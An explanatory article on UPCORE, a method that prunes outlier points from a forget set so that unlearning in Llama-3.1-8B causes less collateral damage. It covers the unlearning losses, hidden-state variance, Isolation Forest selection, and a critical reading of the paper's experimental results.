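# UPCORE: choosing which data to unlearn so that a language model loses less of its other knowledge

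## Unlearning and the damage it does to other knowledge

UPCORE (Utility-Preserving Coreset Selection) is a data-selection method for machine unlearning, the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer produces specified information. It aims to reduce collateral damage, meaning the loss of knowledge or ability outside the set of facts the developer wants removed. Vaidehi Patil, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill introduced it in *UPCORE* (2025). Developers normally run an unlearning algorithm on the whole set of facts they want a language model to forget. UPCORE first removes the facts whose internal representations in the model lie furthest from the rest, and the algorithm then runs on what remains. Because UPCORE changes only the data, it works with any unlearning algorithm that trains on examples.

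The three researchers posted the paper as a preprint on arXiv in February 2025 and revised it that July. Patil (2025), in *Vaidehi Patil CV 2025*, listed it as under review at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In November 2025, the *Vaidehi Patil* page in the bibliography dblp still listed it only as a preprint. ML Anthology, a bibliography of papers at machine-learning venues, does not include it on its *Patil, Vaidehi* page.

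### Why remove knowledge, and what counts as removal

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and some of that text causes problems. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples: a model may reveal a social security number, reproduce passages of the Harry Potter books, or help someone overcome a bottleneck in making a biological weapon. Two privacy laws, the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA, also let people ask for their data to be deleted. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot did not answer questions about them.

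The forget set holds the examples whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. Exact unlearning produces a model that behaves just like one trained from scratch without the forget set. The obvious way to do this is to retrain the model, but that is too expensive for a large language model. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights for a short while to try to bring it close to the retrained model. UPCORE belongs to this second category.

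Judging whether an unlearned model is close enough to one retrained without the data requires a retrained model to compare it with. Maini and colleagues built their benchmark, TOFU, to allow this comparison. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, trained a model on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A second model, trained without those authors, serves as the reference. Patil and colleagues used real facts that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had already learned. No copy of Llama exists that was trained without exactly those facts, so the evidence of forgetting is that the model stops giving the answers. This is a weaker standard because sensitive information can remain in the weights after unlearning, as Maini and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Patil.

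### Three algorithms and their losses

A model with weights $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to answer $y$ given question $x$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the right answer. Patil and colleagues tested UPCORE with three algorithms that instead train the model to make that answer less likely.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set $D_F$. Equivalently, it minimises

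$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling indefinitely. Even after a fact is gone, each step can still change the model's output by a roughly constant amount. Zhang and colleagues observed the result on TOFU and named it catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improves briefly, but performance on everything else drops and the model starts to produce gibberish. On the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting score at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop, which is one reason Patil and colleagues also compare methods over a whole run, using the area under the curve (AUC) of retained performance against forgetting.

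Refusal training swaps the true answer for an uninformative one, $\tilde{y}$, such as "I don't know", and then trains in the normal direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refusal}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\big].$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, so training cannot keep lowering it indefinitely. Its typical fault is that the model overuses the new answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also claimed not to know the answers to commonsense questions.

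Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair of gradient ascent. They adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning and $\beta > 0$ for a constant that the developer sets, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

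Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to about 0.18 when the model gives the answer a tenth of its original probability, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth. A fact that the model has already lost therefore has little further effect on the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved, in the simplified setting of logistic regression, that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The stability makes unlearning slower. Patil and colleagues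 found that NPO needed many more passes through the data before the model stopped giving the unwanted answers.

All three can carry a counterweight. The general objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

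where $D_R$ is the retain set and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Patil and colleagues trained with a retain set in every case, so their "gradient ascent" is closer to what the TOFU benchmark calls gradient difference than to the bare version above. The choice of $\lambda$ matters in a way one might not guess. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5 with NPO, performance on other knowledge rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to about 2 and then got worse. Their conjecture is that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer, which leaves the forget term to work on the specific facts.

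### How the damage spreads

Unlearning removes a good deal of other knowledge even with a retain set. One forget topic in the UPCORE experiments is the location of certain places and institutions. The model has to stop completing "The headquarters of Northeastern University is in" with Boston, and stop placing Kyoto University in Japan. It also gets much worse at questions close in subject to the forget set but outside it, such as which country Rolls-Royce has its headquarters in. Patil and colleagues call these questions neighbourhood data, and had GPT-4o write about 100 for each topic. Ten passes of gradient ascent on the full forget sets brought the score on those sets down to 0.018, as intended. But the average score on neighbourhood questions across six topics also fell, from 0.820 to 0.144, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answers.

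Maini and colleagues saw a similar pattern on TOFU and called it knowledge entanglement. When they made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the invented authors, performance dropped sharply on the other invented authors, dropped less on real authors, and barely changed on general world facts. But knowledge far from the forget set can also be damaged. In the UPCORE experiments, the score on the same benchmark's world facts fell from 0.872 to 0.446.

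The basic reason is that a model has no separate place for each fact. An update changes weights, and the same weights take part in answering thousands of other questions. The set-up that Patil and colleagues used for gradient ascent makes this unusually easy to see. They changed only the weights of one part of the network, the feed-forward block of layer 7, and they used LoRA, a technique that restricts the change to a matrix of low rank. For gradient ascent the rank was 1. If a weight matrix $W$ receives an internal vector $h$, the edited matrix computes

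$$W'h = Wh + c\,(a \cdot h)\,b,$$

where training chooses the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is a constant. Every input passes through this formula, whatever its subject. The edit pushes the output in the one direction $b$, by an amount that depends on how far $h$ points along $a$. A question about the headquarters of Rolls-Royce presumably produces a vector much like the one for the headquarters of Northeastern University, and so gets much the same push.

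The retain set can correct for this only where it has examples. Patil and colleagues sorted their questions into seven topics and chose one at random as the retain set, so knowledge close to the other six is mostly unprotected. The forget and retain terms of the objective can also conflict. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, a 2025 computer vision paper, treats this conflict between their gradients as a central difficulty of approximate unlearning.

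Unlearning longer texts does damage in another way. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues point out in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* that the usual methods make every word in a target document less likely, including pronouns, prepositions and common nouns that carry general knowledge. This probably explains little of the loss in the location example, where each answer is a single word such as "Boston".

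### Scoring what survives

The scores above are ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. For a one-word reference, this checks whether the answer contains that word, but for full sentences the score can be misleading. One TOFU reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that gives the same sentence with "Romance" at the end gets the only fact wrong and still scores 0.8.

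Model utility is a broader score, also from TOFU, for how well the model keeps what it should know. Maini and colleagues take three datasets (the retain set, questions about real authors, and world facts) and compute three numbers on each:

- the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length on the retain set and taken as a share among multiple-choice options on the other two;
- ROUGE-L recall;
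- a score based on the truth ratio $R$, which divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one. The score is $\max(0, 1 - R)$, so higher is better.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, $9 / \sum_i (1/m_i)$. Maini and colleagues chose it so that the other numbers could not mask a very low one. If eight of the nine are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

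Patil and colleagues describe the metric loosely. They once define it as a harmonic mean of answer probabilities, which leaves out ROUGE and the truth ratio. Elsewhere they credit it to Maini and colleagues and say it aggregates multiple metrics, so they probably mean the nine-part score.

Even in its proper form, the score has a known weakness. *TULIP* (2026) cites a case on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Patil and colleagues used, in which utility rose from 0.627 before unlearning to 0.690 after. Unlearning only removes information, so an accurate measure of retained knowledge should not rise. The proposed explanation is that unlearning disturbs the probability terms, which can raise the harmonic mean even when the model's answers stay the same or get worse. A gain in model utility is therefore more trustworthy when the ROUGE scores on retained knowledge also rise.

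### What a coreset usually is

Attempts to limit the damage have often modified the loss. *Exploring Criteria of Loss* (2025) groups several of them, including NPO with its fading weight, as loss reweighting. UPCORE instead modifies the forget set, and borrows the word "coreset" from research on efficient training. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling*, explain that a coreset in that field is a small, representative subset of the training data that gives nearly the performance of the whole. Its purpose is to save computation. Patil and colleagues use "coreset", or "core forget set", for the part of the forget set that they keep and train on. They discard the other points to preserve the model's other knowledge, and any saving in computation is incidental.

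Other unlearning research uses "coreset" in the older sense. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found that a very small part of the forget set can be enough to make a model forget, and that choosing examples at random works about as robustly as more elaborate selection. This suggests that UPCORE can leave out some of the facts without spoiling the forgetting. It also means that successful forgetting on a reduced set doesn't show that the points were well chosen. A fair test has to compare the damage to other knowledge under UPCORE with the damage from unlearning a random subset of the same size.

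## How UPCORE decides which points to remove

Patil and colleagues state their goal as an optimisation problem. Let $D$ be the data the model learned from, $D_F$ the forget set and $D_C$ the core forget set. The algorithm turns the original model $M$ into an unlearned model $M'$. The best core forget set is then

$$D_C^{*} = \arg\min_{D_C \subseteq D_F}\Big[\mathrm{Damage}(M, M', D \setminus D_F) - \lambda\,\mathrm{DelAcc}(M', D_F)\Big].$$

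Damage stands for collateral damage, and DelAcc (deletion accuracy) measures how thoroughly the model forgets the forget set. DelAcc covers all of $D_F$, so a subset scores badly if the model still knows the facts in $D_F$ that the subset leaves out. The constant $\lambda > 0$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to damage, and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ that weights the retain set during training.

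Testing every possible subset is infeasible. A forget set in the main experiments has about 400 points, there are roughly $2 \times 10^{55}$ ways to drop 40 of them, and scoring each one takes a full unlearning run and an evaluation. Patil and colleagues therefore looked for a property of the forget set that they could measure before unlearning and that would predict the damage, and they chose variance. The resulting method does not use the constant $\lambda$. Instead, the developer chooses what share of the points to remove.

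### Hidden state variance

When a language model processes a question, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). Hidden state variance (HSV) uses one hidden state per question, taken from the penultimate layer at the question's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates.

The measure comes from Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. They add up the variances of the separate coordinates, which is the trace of the covariance matrix. For $n$ questions with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and mean $\bar{h}$, this equals the average squared distance from the mean:

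$$\mathrm{HSV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2.$$

The calculation doesn't use the reference answers. But at the last token of "The headquarters of Northeastern University is in", the model is about to produce the answer, so the vector probably contains a lot of information about that answer. If so, a forget set whose answers are all cities would tend to have a lower HSV than one that mixes cities, languages and continents.

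A toy case with one coordinate shows how much a single point can contribute to the variance. Take the ten values 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 12. Their mean is 3 and their squared distances from it add up to 96, so the variance is 9.6. The 12 accounts for 81 of the 96. Without it, the variance drops to 0.67. Removing any other value instead would raise the variance above 10.

Real forget sets are less lopsided. Patil and colleagues found that HSV falls almost linearly as UPCORE removes a larger share of the points. If a handful of extreme points accounted for most of the variance, HSV would drop steeply at first and then level off. So the "outliers" UPCORE removes are probably the outer part of a fairly continuous spread.

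### Does variance predict damage?

To test the link, Patil and colleagues generated question-answer pairs from Wikipedia documents on a range of topics. They made the model unlearn one topic at a time, with the same number of passes through the data, and measured its model utility afterwards. Utility tended to be lower after unlearning topics with higher HSV. The Pearson correlation was -0.714, where -1 is a perfect downward line. HSV therefore accounts for about half of the variation in utility between topics (the squared correlation is 0.51).

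How reliable this is depends on the number of topics, which the paper's text doesn't give. The table shows the range of true correlations compatible with the measured one, using the standard 95% approximation. The last column shows the range for a measured correlation of -0.02, the value the researchers found for two other attributes.

| Number of topics | Range if the measured value is -0.714 | Range if the measured value is -0.02 |
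|---|---|---|
| 6 | -0.97 to 0.23 | -0.82 to 0.80 |
| 10 | -0.93 to -0.15 | -0.64 to 0.62 |
| 20 | -0.88 to -0.40 | -0.46 to 0.43 |

The main experiments use six forget topics. If the Wikipedia study used a similar number, its result could be due to chance, because a correlation of this size needs at least eight topics to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Patil and colleagues also correlated HSV with each of their five AUC scores across six topics. All five correlations were negative, as they expected, ranging from -0.371 for world facts to -0.612 for model utility. But the scores come from the same unlearning runs, so the correlations aren't five separate confirmations. With only six topics, a correlation would have to be below -0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the five is.

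Testing more topics would show whether HSV predicts damage, but not whether outliers cause it. The study compares whole topics, while UPCORE removes individual points within a topic. A topic with high HSV is probably broad, and a broad topic is related to more of the model's other knowledge. Unlearning it could therefore do more damage even if its outliers were no more harmful than its typical points. Outliers account for much of the variance by definition, but showing that they also cause much of the damage would take separate evidence.

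Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found a similar gap in their own data. They trained Llama-2-7B on 21 multiple-choice tasks, then trained it on random answers to make it forget each task, and checked whether it also failed on new questions from the same task. Forgetting spread to new questions more readily in tasks with low variance, though the relationship was weak. None of their measures predicted which individual examples the model would forget. They studied what the model forgets, not the damage to its other knowledge, so this doesn't refute UPCORE, but it shows that a pattern across tasks can disappear at the level of single examples.

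Another problem is that HSV describes vectors in the penultimate layer, while Patil and colleagues edit the weights of layer 7. Points that lie far apart in the penultimate layer may lie close together in layer 7. HSV is therefore at best a predictor of damage, without an established mechanism.

A direct test would be to unlearn the same topic with and without particular points, and check whether removing points with higher outlier scores reduces the damage more. The comparison with a random subset tests only the selection as a whole, though a developer would care most about that.

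### Confidence, gradients and difficulty

Patil and colleagues looked at two other attributes that might explain the damage. One was the model's confidence in its answers on the forget set before unlearning, which had a correlation of -0.021 with the drop in model utility.

The other was gradient similarity. An example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss on that example fastest. Patil and colleagues compared the gradients of each forget topic with those of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and found almost no correlation (-0.020) between this similarity and the drop in MMLU performance. This is surprising, because raising the loss on the forget set should also raise it on other data with similar gradients.

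Neither result rules out a link, because with six topics the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.8 in either direction. The gradient test also measured damage differently from the HSV test, so the two results don't show that variance is the better predictor.

Later work on gradients seems at first to contradict the null result. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, an unlearning method that puts forgetting ahead of retention, give each forget example $x$ a difficulty index:

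$$\mathrm{UDI}(x) = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_f(x) \rVert + \big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_f, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_r)\big) + \Delta\ell(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain data. The index adds the size of the example's gradient, a term for conflict between the forget and retain gradients, and the distance between the example's loss and the level at which unlearning stops. Under gradient ascent, its rank correlation with lost utility was 0.71. The correlation was 0.58 with a retain term in the loss, which is closer to the UPCORE set-up, and 0.45 under NPO.

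The 0.71 is for the whole index, and gradient conflict may have contributed little to it, because the conflict term can only range from 0 to 2 while the size of a gradient has no upper limit. The sign of the term is also odd. Asif and Amiri warn elsewhere that forgetting interferes with retention when the two gradients point the same way, yet $1 - \mathrm{sim}$ is smallest in that case. The index also ranks single examples using gradients from the retain data, whereas Patil and colleagues compared whole topics using gradients from MMLU. The two results are compatible, and whether gradient similarity predicts damage remains open.

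Gradients may still be a useful basis for choosing data. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) averages the gradients of a few examples of unwanted output, then picks a small forget set whose combined gradients match that average. This method preserved more utility in most settings than an earlier gradient-based one, with comparable forgetting. The paper cites UPCORE but does not test against it.

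Other researchers have looked inside the model for what makes an example difficult. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, work with circuits, the internal connections that a model relies on to produce a particular answer. They built one reference circuit from examples that unlearning erased easily and another from examples that survived it. If an example's own circuit has similarity $s_E$ to the easy reference and $s_H$ to the hard one, its score is

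$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

With $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$, the score is 0.25, towards the easy end of a scale from 0 to 1.

This score mostly measures how hard examples are to erase. Cheng and colleagues replaced the default forget set in the TOFU benchmark with one made of hard examples, and averaged the results over four unlearning algorithms. The forgetting score fell from 57.8 to 43.7, while performance on retained data fell from 66.7 to 64.3. The drop in forgetting was about six times as large as the drop in retained performance. The experiment didn't test whether confidence or gradient similarity predicts damage, so it doesn't bear directly on the null results.

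### Closeness to other knowledge

Research on which retained points unlearning harms most poses a more serious challenge to UPCORE. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analysed gradient ascent in linear regression. When the algorithm unlearns a point $x_f$, the extra error on a retained point $x_q$ is approximately proportional to $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$, so it grows as the two points align more closely. They saw the same pattern in image classifiers, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports it for language models, where the retained examples closest to the forget set lost the most ROUGE-L.

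In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each and ran three unlearning algorithms on two models, including the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained regression models that used 80 features of the texts to predict the damage. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the centres of the forget set and the evaluation data, with less damage at greater distances. Features of the forget set alone were weaker predictors.

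One of those features had the opposite relationship to damage from the one UPCORE assumes for HSV. Forget sets whose passages were more alike did more damage, not less. The two studies measured both similarity and damage differently, however. Su and colleagues measured similarity with a separate text-embedding model instead of the hidden states of the model they were unlearning, and damage as the rise in perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) relative to the rise on the forget set. A single coefficient among 80 overlapping features is also hard to interpret. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that low variance means low damage in general.

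Closeness could also explain why variance would matter. For a different algorithm, which trains on random labels, Dolgova and Stich show that the effect on a retained point depends on how much of it lies in the space spanned by the forgotten points. A scattered forget set spans more directions, so unlearning it should affect more of the model's other knowledge.

But on this explanation, an isolated forget point does harm only if there is knowledge worth keeping nearby. UPCORE can't account for this because it selects points using only the forget set. It removes an isolated point even if nothing valuable is near it, and keeps a central point even if it is close to knowledge the developer wants to preserve.

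### From hidden states to a core forget set

The procedure has four stages. The first is to run every question in the forget set through the model and save the vector that HSV uses. This takes one pass per question and no training.

The second stage fits an Isolation Forest, an outlier detector from 2008, to these vectors. The detector builds a tree by picking a random coordinate, picking a random value between the smallest and largest in that coordinate, and dividing the points at that value. It then divides each group the same way. The method relies on the fact that an unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits, as SNAD's guide to one implementation, *Exploring Isolation Forest*, explains. In the toy list above, the first split falls between 1 and 12, and has a 9 in 11 chance of landing between 3 and 12, which would isolate the 12 immediately.

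One tree is a poor guide, since the path to a given point may involve only a dozen or so of the 4,096 coordinates. The forest therefore averages over many trees. If $h(d)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate point $d$, its anomaly score is

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = 2^{-h(d)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $H(i) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{i}$. The quantity $c(n)$ is the average depth in a random binary search tree with $n$ points. A point at exactly this depth scores 0.5, and a point that separates almost at once scores close to 1. For a forget set of 400 points, $c(400)$ is about 11.14. A point with an average depth of 6 then scores about 0.69, and one with a depth of 12 scores about 0.47.

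Isolation Forest doesn't minimise variance directly, but Patil and colleagues found that the core forget set had a clearly lower HSV than a random subset on all six topics. They use Isolation Forest instead of simply dropping the points furthest from the mean because, they argue, distance-based detectors can fail when the data have many dimensions.

In the third stage, UPCORE keeps the points that score no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

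$$D_C = \{d \in D_F \mid \mathrm{score}(d) \leq \tau\}.$$

The developer sets $\tau$ by fixing either the size of the core forget set or the share of points to remove. The main experiments remove 10%, so from a set of 400 points UPCORE removes the 40 with the highest scores and keeps 360. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, so $c(n)$, which is the same for every point, doesn't affect it. Because the share is fixed, UPCORE removes 40 points even from a compact forget set with no real outliers. Patil and colleagues tried other shares and two other outlier detectors in separate experiments.

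The last stage runs the chosen unlearning algorithm on the remaining 360 points, the core forget set, with the retain set and loss unchanged. The developer also wants the model to forget the 40 pruned points, but the algorithm doesn't train on them. UPCORE relies on positive transfer, in which forgetting spreads from the core forget set to the pruned points.

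## What the experiments measured and found

Patil and colleagues tested UPCORE on facts that Llama-3.1-8B could already recall, from two public collections. Counterfact, a benchmark for editing single facts in a model, contains sentences to complete, and they kept those with a one-token answer, such as "The official language of Caslano is" (Italian). TriviaQA contains trivia questions with longer answers. One asks which 1989 film the line "I'll have what she's having" comes from. Patil and colleagues left out the TriviaQA questions on which the model scored zero before unlearning, since it had nothing to forget there.

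Patil and colleagues used a topic model to sort each collection into seven topics, which they wanted to be similar in size to the forget sets in TOFU. One topic served as the retain set, and the language model had to forget each of the other six in a separate run. Most of the results are averages over those six topics.

A sentence-embedding model filtered out neighbourhood questions that overlapped with the forget set. The filter was needed because the sample question in the prompt to GPT-4o asks which country Kyoto University is in, a fact that the location topic requires the language model to forget. Other neighbourhood questions are fairly distant in subject. One for the location topic asks for the citizenship of Ramaz Chkhikvadze, a Georgian actor, and resembles the forget set mainly in having a country as its answer.

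All three algorithms edited layer 7. Patil and colleagues chose that layer because, on held-out Counterfact questions, editing it preserved the most model utility for a given amount of forgetting. Refusal training and NPO used LoRA updates of rank 4 instead of rank 1.

Each UPCORE run had two baselines. One unlearned the complete forget set, and the other unlearned a random subset the same size as the core forget set. The random subset controls for the effect of using less data. Dropping any 40 of 400 questions shortens each pass through the data by a tenth, so the model gets fewer updates and may lose less other knowledge.

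### The area under the curve

A score at one checkpoint depends heavily on when the developer stops unlearning, so Patil and colleagues plot the checkpoints from each run as a curve. The horizontal axis is 1 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set, so points further right mean more forgetting. The vertical axis is a score for retained knowledge, such as ROUGE on the neighbourhood questions. The AUC is the area under this curve.

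Here are two invented runs with three checkpoints each:

| Checkpoint | Run A: forgetting | Run A: retained | Run B: forgetting | Run B: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| After 5 passes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After 10 passes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The area for run A is the sum of each stretch's width times its average height, or 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.575. Run B does no damage, but its area is only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 because it covers less than half of the axis. A low AUC can therefore mean heavy damage or slow forgetting, so AUC is better for comparing selections under one algorithm, where the curves should cover similar ranges, than for comparing algorithms.

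### Results on Counterfact

UPCORE had the highest average AUC in all 15 comparisons:

| Algorithm | Selection | Neighbourhood | Retain set | World facts | Real authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Complete | 0.568 | 0.488 | 0.720 | 0.891 | 0.343 |
| | Random | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.731 | 0.907 | 0.353 |
| | UPCORE | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.769 | 0.933 | 0.387 |
| Refusal | Complete | 0.488 | 0.493 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.366 |
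| | Random | 0.458 | 0.456 | 0.644 | 0.819 | 0.332 |
| | UPCORE | 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.381 |
| NPO | Complete | 0.237 | 0.281 | 0.192 | 0.342 | 0.199 |
| | Random | 0.271 | 0.253 | 0.195 | 0.308 | 0.186 |
| | UPCORE | 0.319 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.414 | 0.248 |

Patil and colleagues report an improvement of 3 to 7 points, where one point is 0.01, but the gains over the complete set range from 0.007 (refusal training, retain set) to 0.082 (NPO, neighbourhood). The gains over the random subset range from 0.026 to 0.106.

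The NPO scores are far lower than the others. Patil and colleagues attribute this to slow forgetting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because NPO also made the model lose a good deal of general knowledge. ROUGE never exceeds 1, so an area of 0.342 on real authors means that the NPO curves cover at least 0.342 of the axis on average. The untouched model scores 0.872 on world facts, so without any damage the area for world facts would have been at least 0.872 × 0.342, or 0.298, but it was 0.192.

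UPCORE's large gains under NPO are also harder to interpret. All five areas rose by 17% to 35%, but some of that increase could come from a run that forgot more and so covered more of the axis. Gradient ascent gives a cleaner comparison because all three selections brought the forget score close to zero. With gradient ascent, UPCORE gained 0.035 to 0.049 over the complete set and 0.026 to 0.050 over the random subset.

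### How much could be chance

Under refusal training, leaving out a random tenth of the questions lowered all five scores, by 0.030 to 0.071. Variance doesn't explain the drop, since a random subset should have about the same HSV as the full set. UPCORE leaves out just as many questions and its scores rose, so the drop probably didn't happen because fewer questions slowed the forgetting and shortened the curve. Chance differences between runs are a plausible cause. If they are the cause, such differences can be as large as most of UPCORE's gains.

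UPCORE came first in all 15 comparisons, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gap. It is weaker evidence than 15 independent wins would be, because the five scores for each algorithm come from the same runs. If those five scores always moved together and the selection made no difference, UPCORE would still come first under all three algorithms about once in 27 tries.

Patil and colleagues report neither repeated runs with different random seeds nor error bars, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. Such variation can be large when unlearning is applied to image classifiers. In *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating image unlearning, ten seeds of a method called Random Labels gave forget-set accuracies that averaged 49 percentage points below those of a retrained model, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Some of that spread comes from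 training a new original model for each seed, whereas every UPCORE run starts from the same Llama weights.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that the original training usually causes more of the variation in results than the unlearning does. The Random Labels method was an exception when the task was to forget part of a class. The UPCORE results should therefore vary less than the image results, but they can still depend on the order of the data and on which random subset is drawn. Averaging over six topics removes only part of this variation. Patil and colleagues have published their code and topic datasets, including the scripts that compute the AUC, so other researchers could repeat the experiments.

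### Longer answers and reworded questions

Patil and colleagues ran the TriviaQA test with gradient ascent only. They also checked whether forgetting on Counterfact carried over to two kinds of reworded prompts. The rephrased prompts come from Counterfact and change little, for example "Northeastern University headquarters is in". The other prompts, which they call jailbreaks, give the model a role to imagine, such as a college admissions officer telling a prospective student where the university has its headquarters. For these two tests, the horizontal axis shows forgetting on the reworded prompts, while the questions about retained knowledge stay the same.

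The table gives the difference in AUC between UPCORE and each baseline:

| Test | UPCORE's gain over | Neighbourhood | Retain set | World facts | Real authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Complete | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| | Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Role-play prompts | Complete | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| | Random | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
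| Rephrased prompts | Complete | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| | Random | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.017 |

UPCORE came first in every comparison, but its advantage on TriviaQA was very small. Its largest gain there was 0.033, on neighbourhood questions. The random subset gained 0.019, so more of UPCORE's gain came from unlearning fewer questions than from choosing which ones to unlearn.

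The TriviaQA areas are also low in absolute terms. With the complete set, the area for real authors was 0.155, compared with 0.891 on Counterfact. This may be partly because the model didn't have a perfect score on the TriviaQA questions to begin with, so the curves start further right. But unlearning also badly damaged the model's knowledge of real authors. The neighbourhood area was 0.285, so the curves must cover at least that much of the axis. Since the untouched model has a perfect score on real authors, that score must have dropped by almost half or more, averaged along the curve. UPCORE helped very little, raising the area only to 0.158.

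The reworded prompts also gave lower areas than the original ones. For real authors, the area with the complete set fell from 0.891 to 0.743 on role-play prompts and 0.655 on rephrased ones. The curves are still the same height, so they must cover less of the horizontal axis. Either the model still answered some reworded prompts after unlearning, or it had failed some of them beforehand. The role-play prompts are a mild test, because Patil and colleagues began their instruction to GPT-4o for writing them by stating that they were asking for nothing adversarial.

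### The model after ten passes

An area says little about the state of the model that a developer would end up with. For gradient ascent on Counterfact, Patil and colleagues also report the scores after the tenth pass through the data:

| Selection | Forget set (lower is better) | Neighbourhood | Retain set | World facts | Real authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.546 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.433 |
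| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.381 | 0.446 | 0.669 | 0.182 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.411 | 0.499 | 0.724 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.528 | 0.706 | 0.350 |

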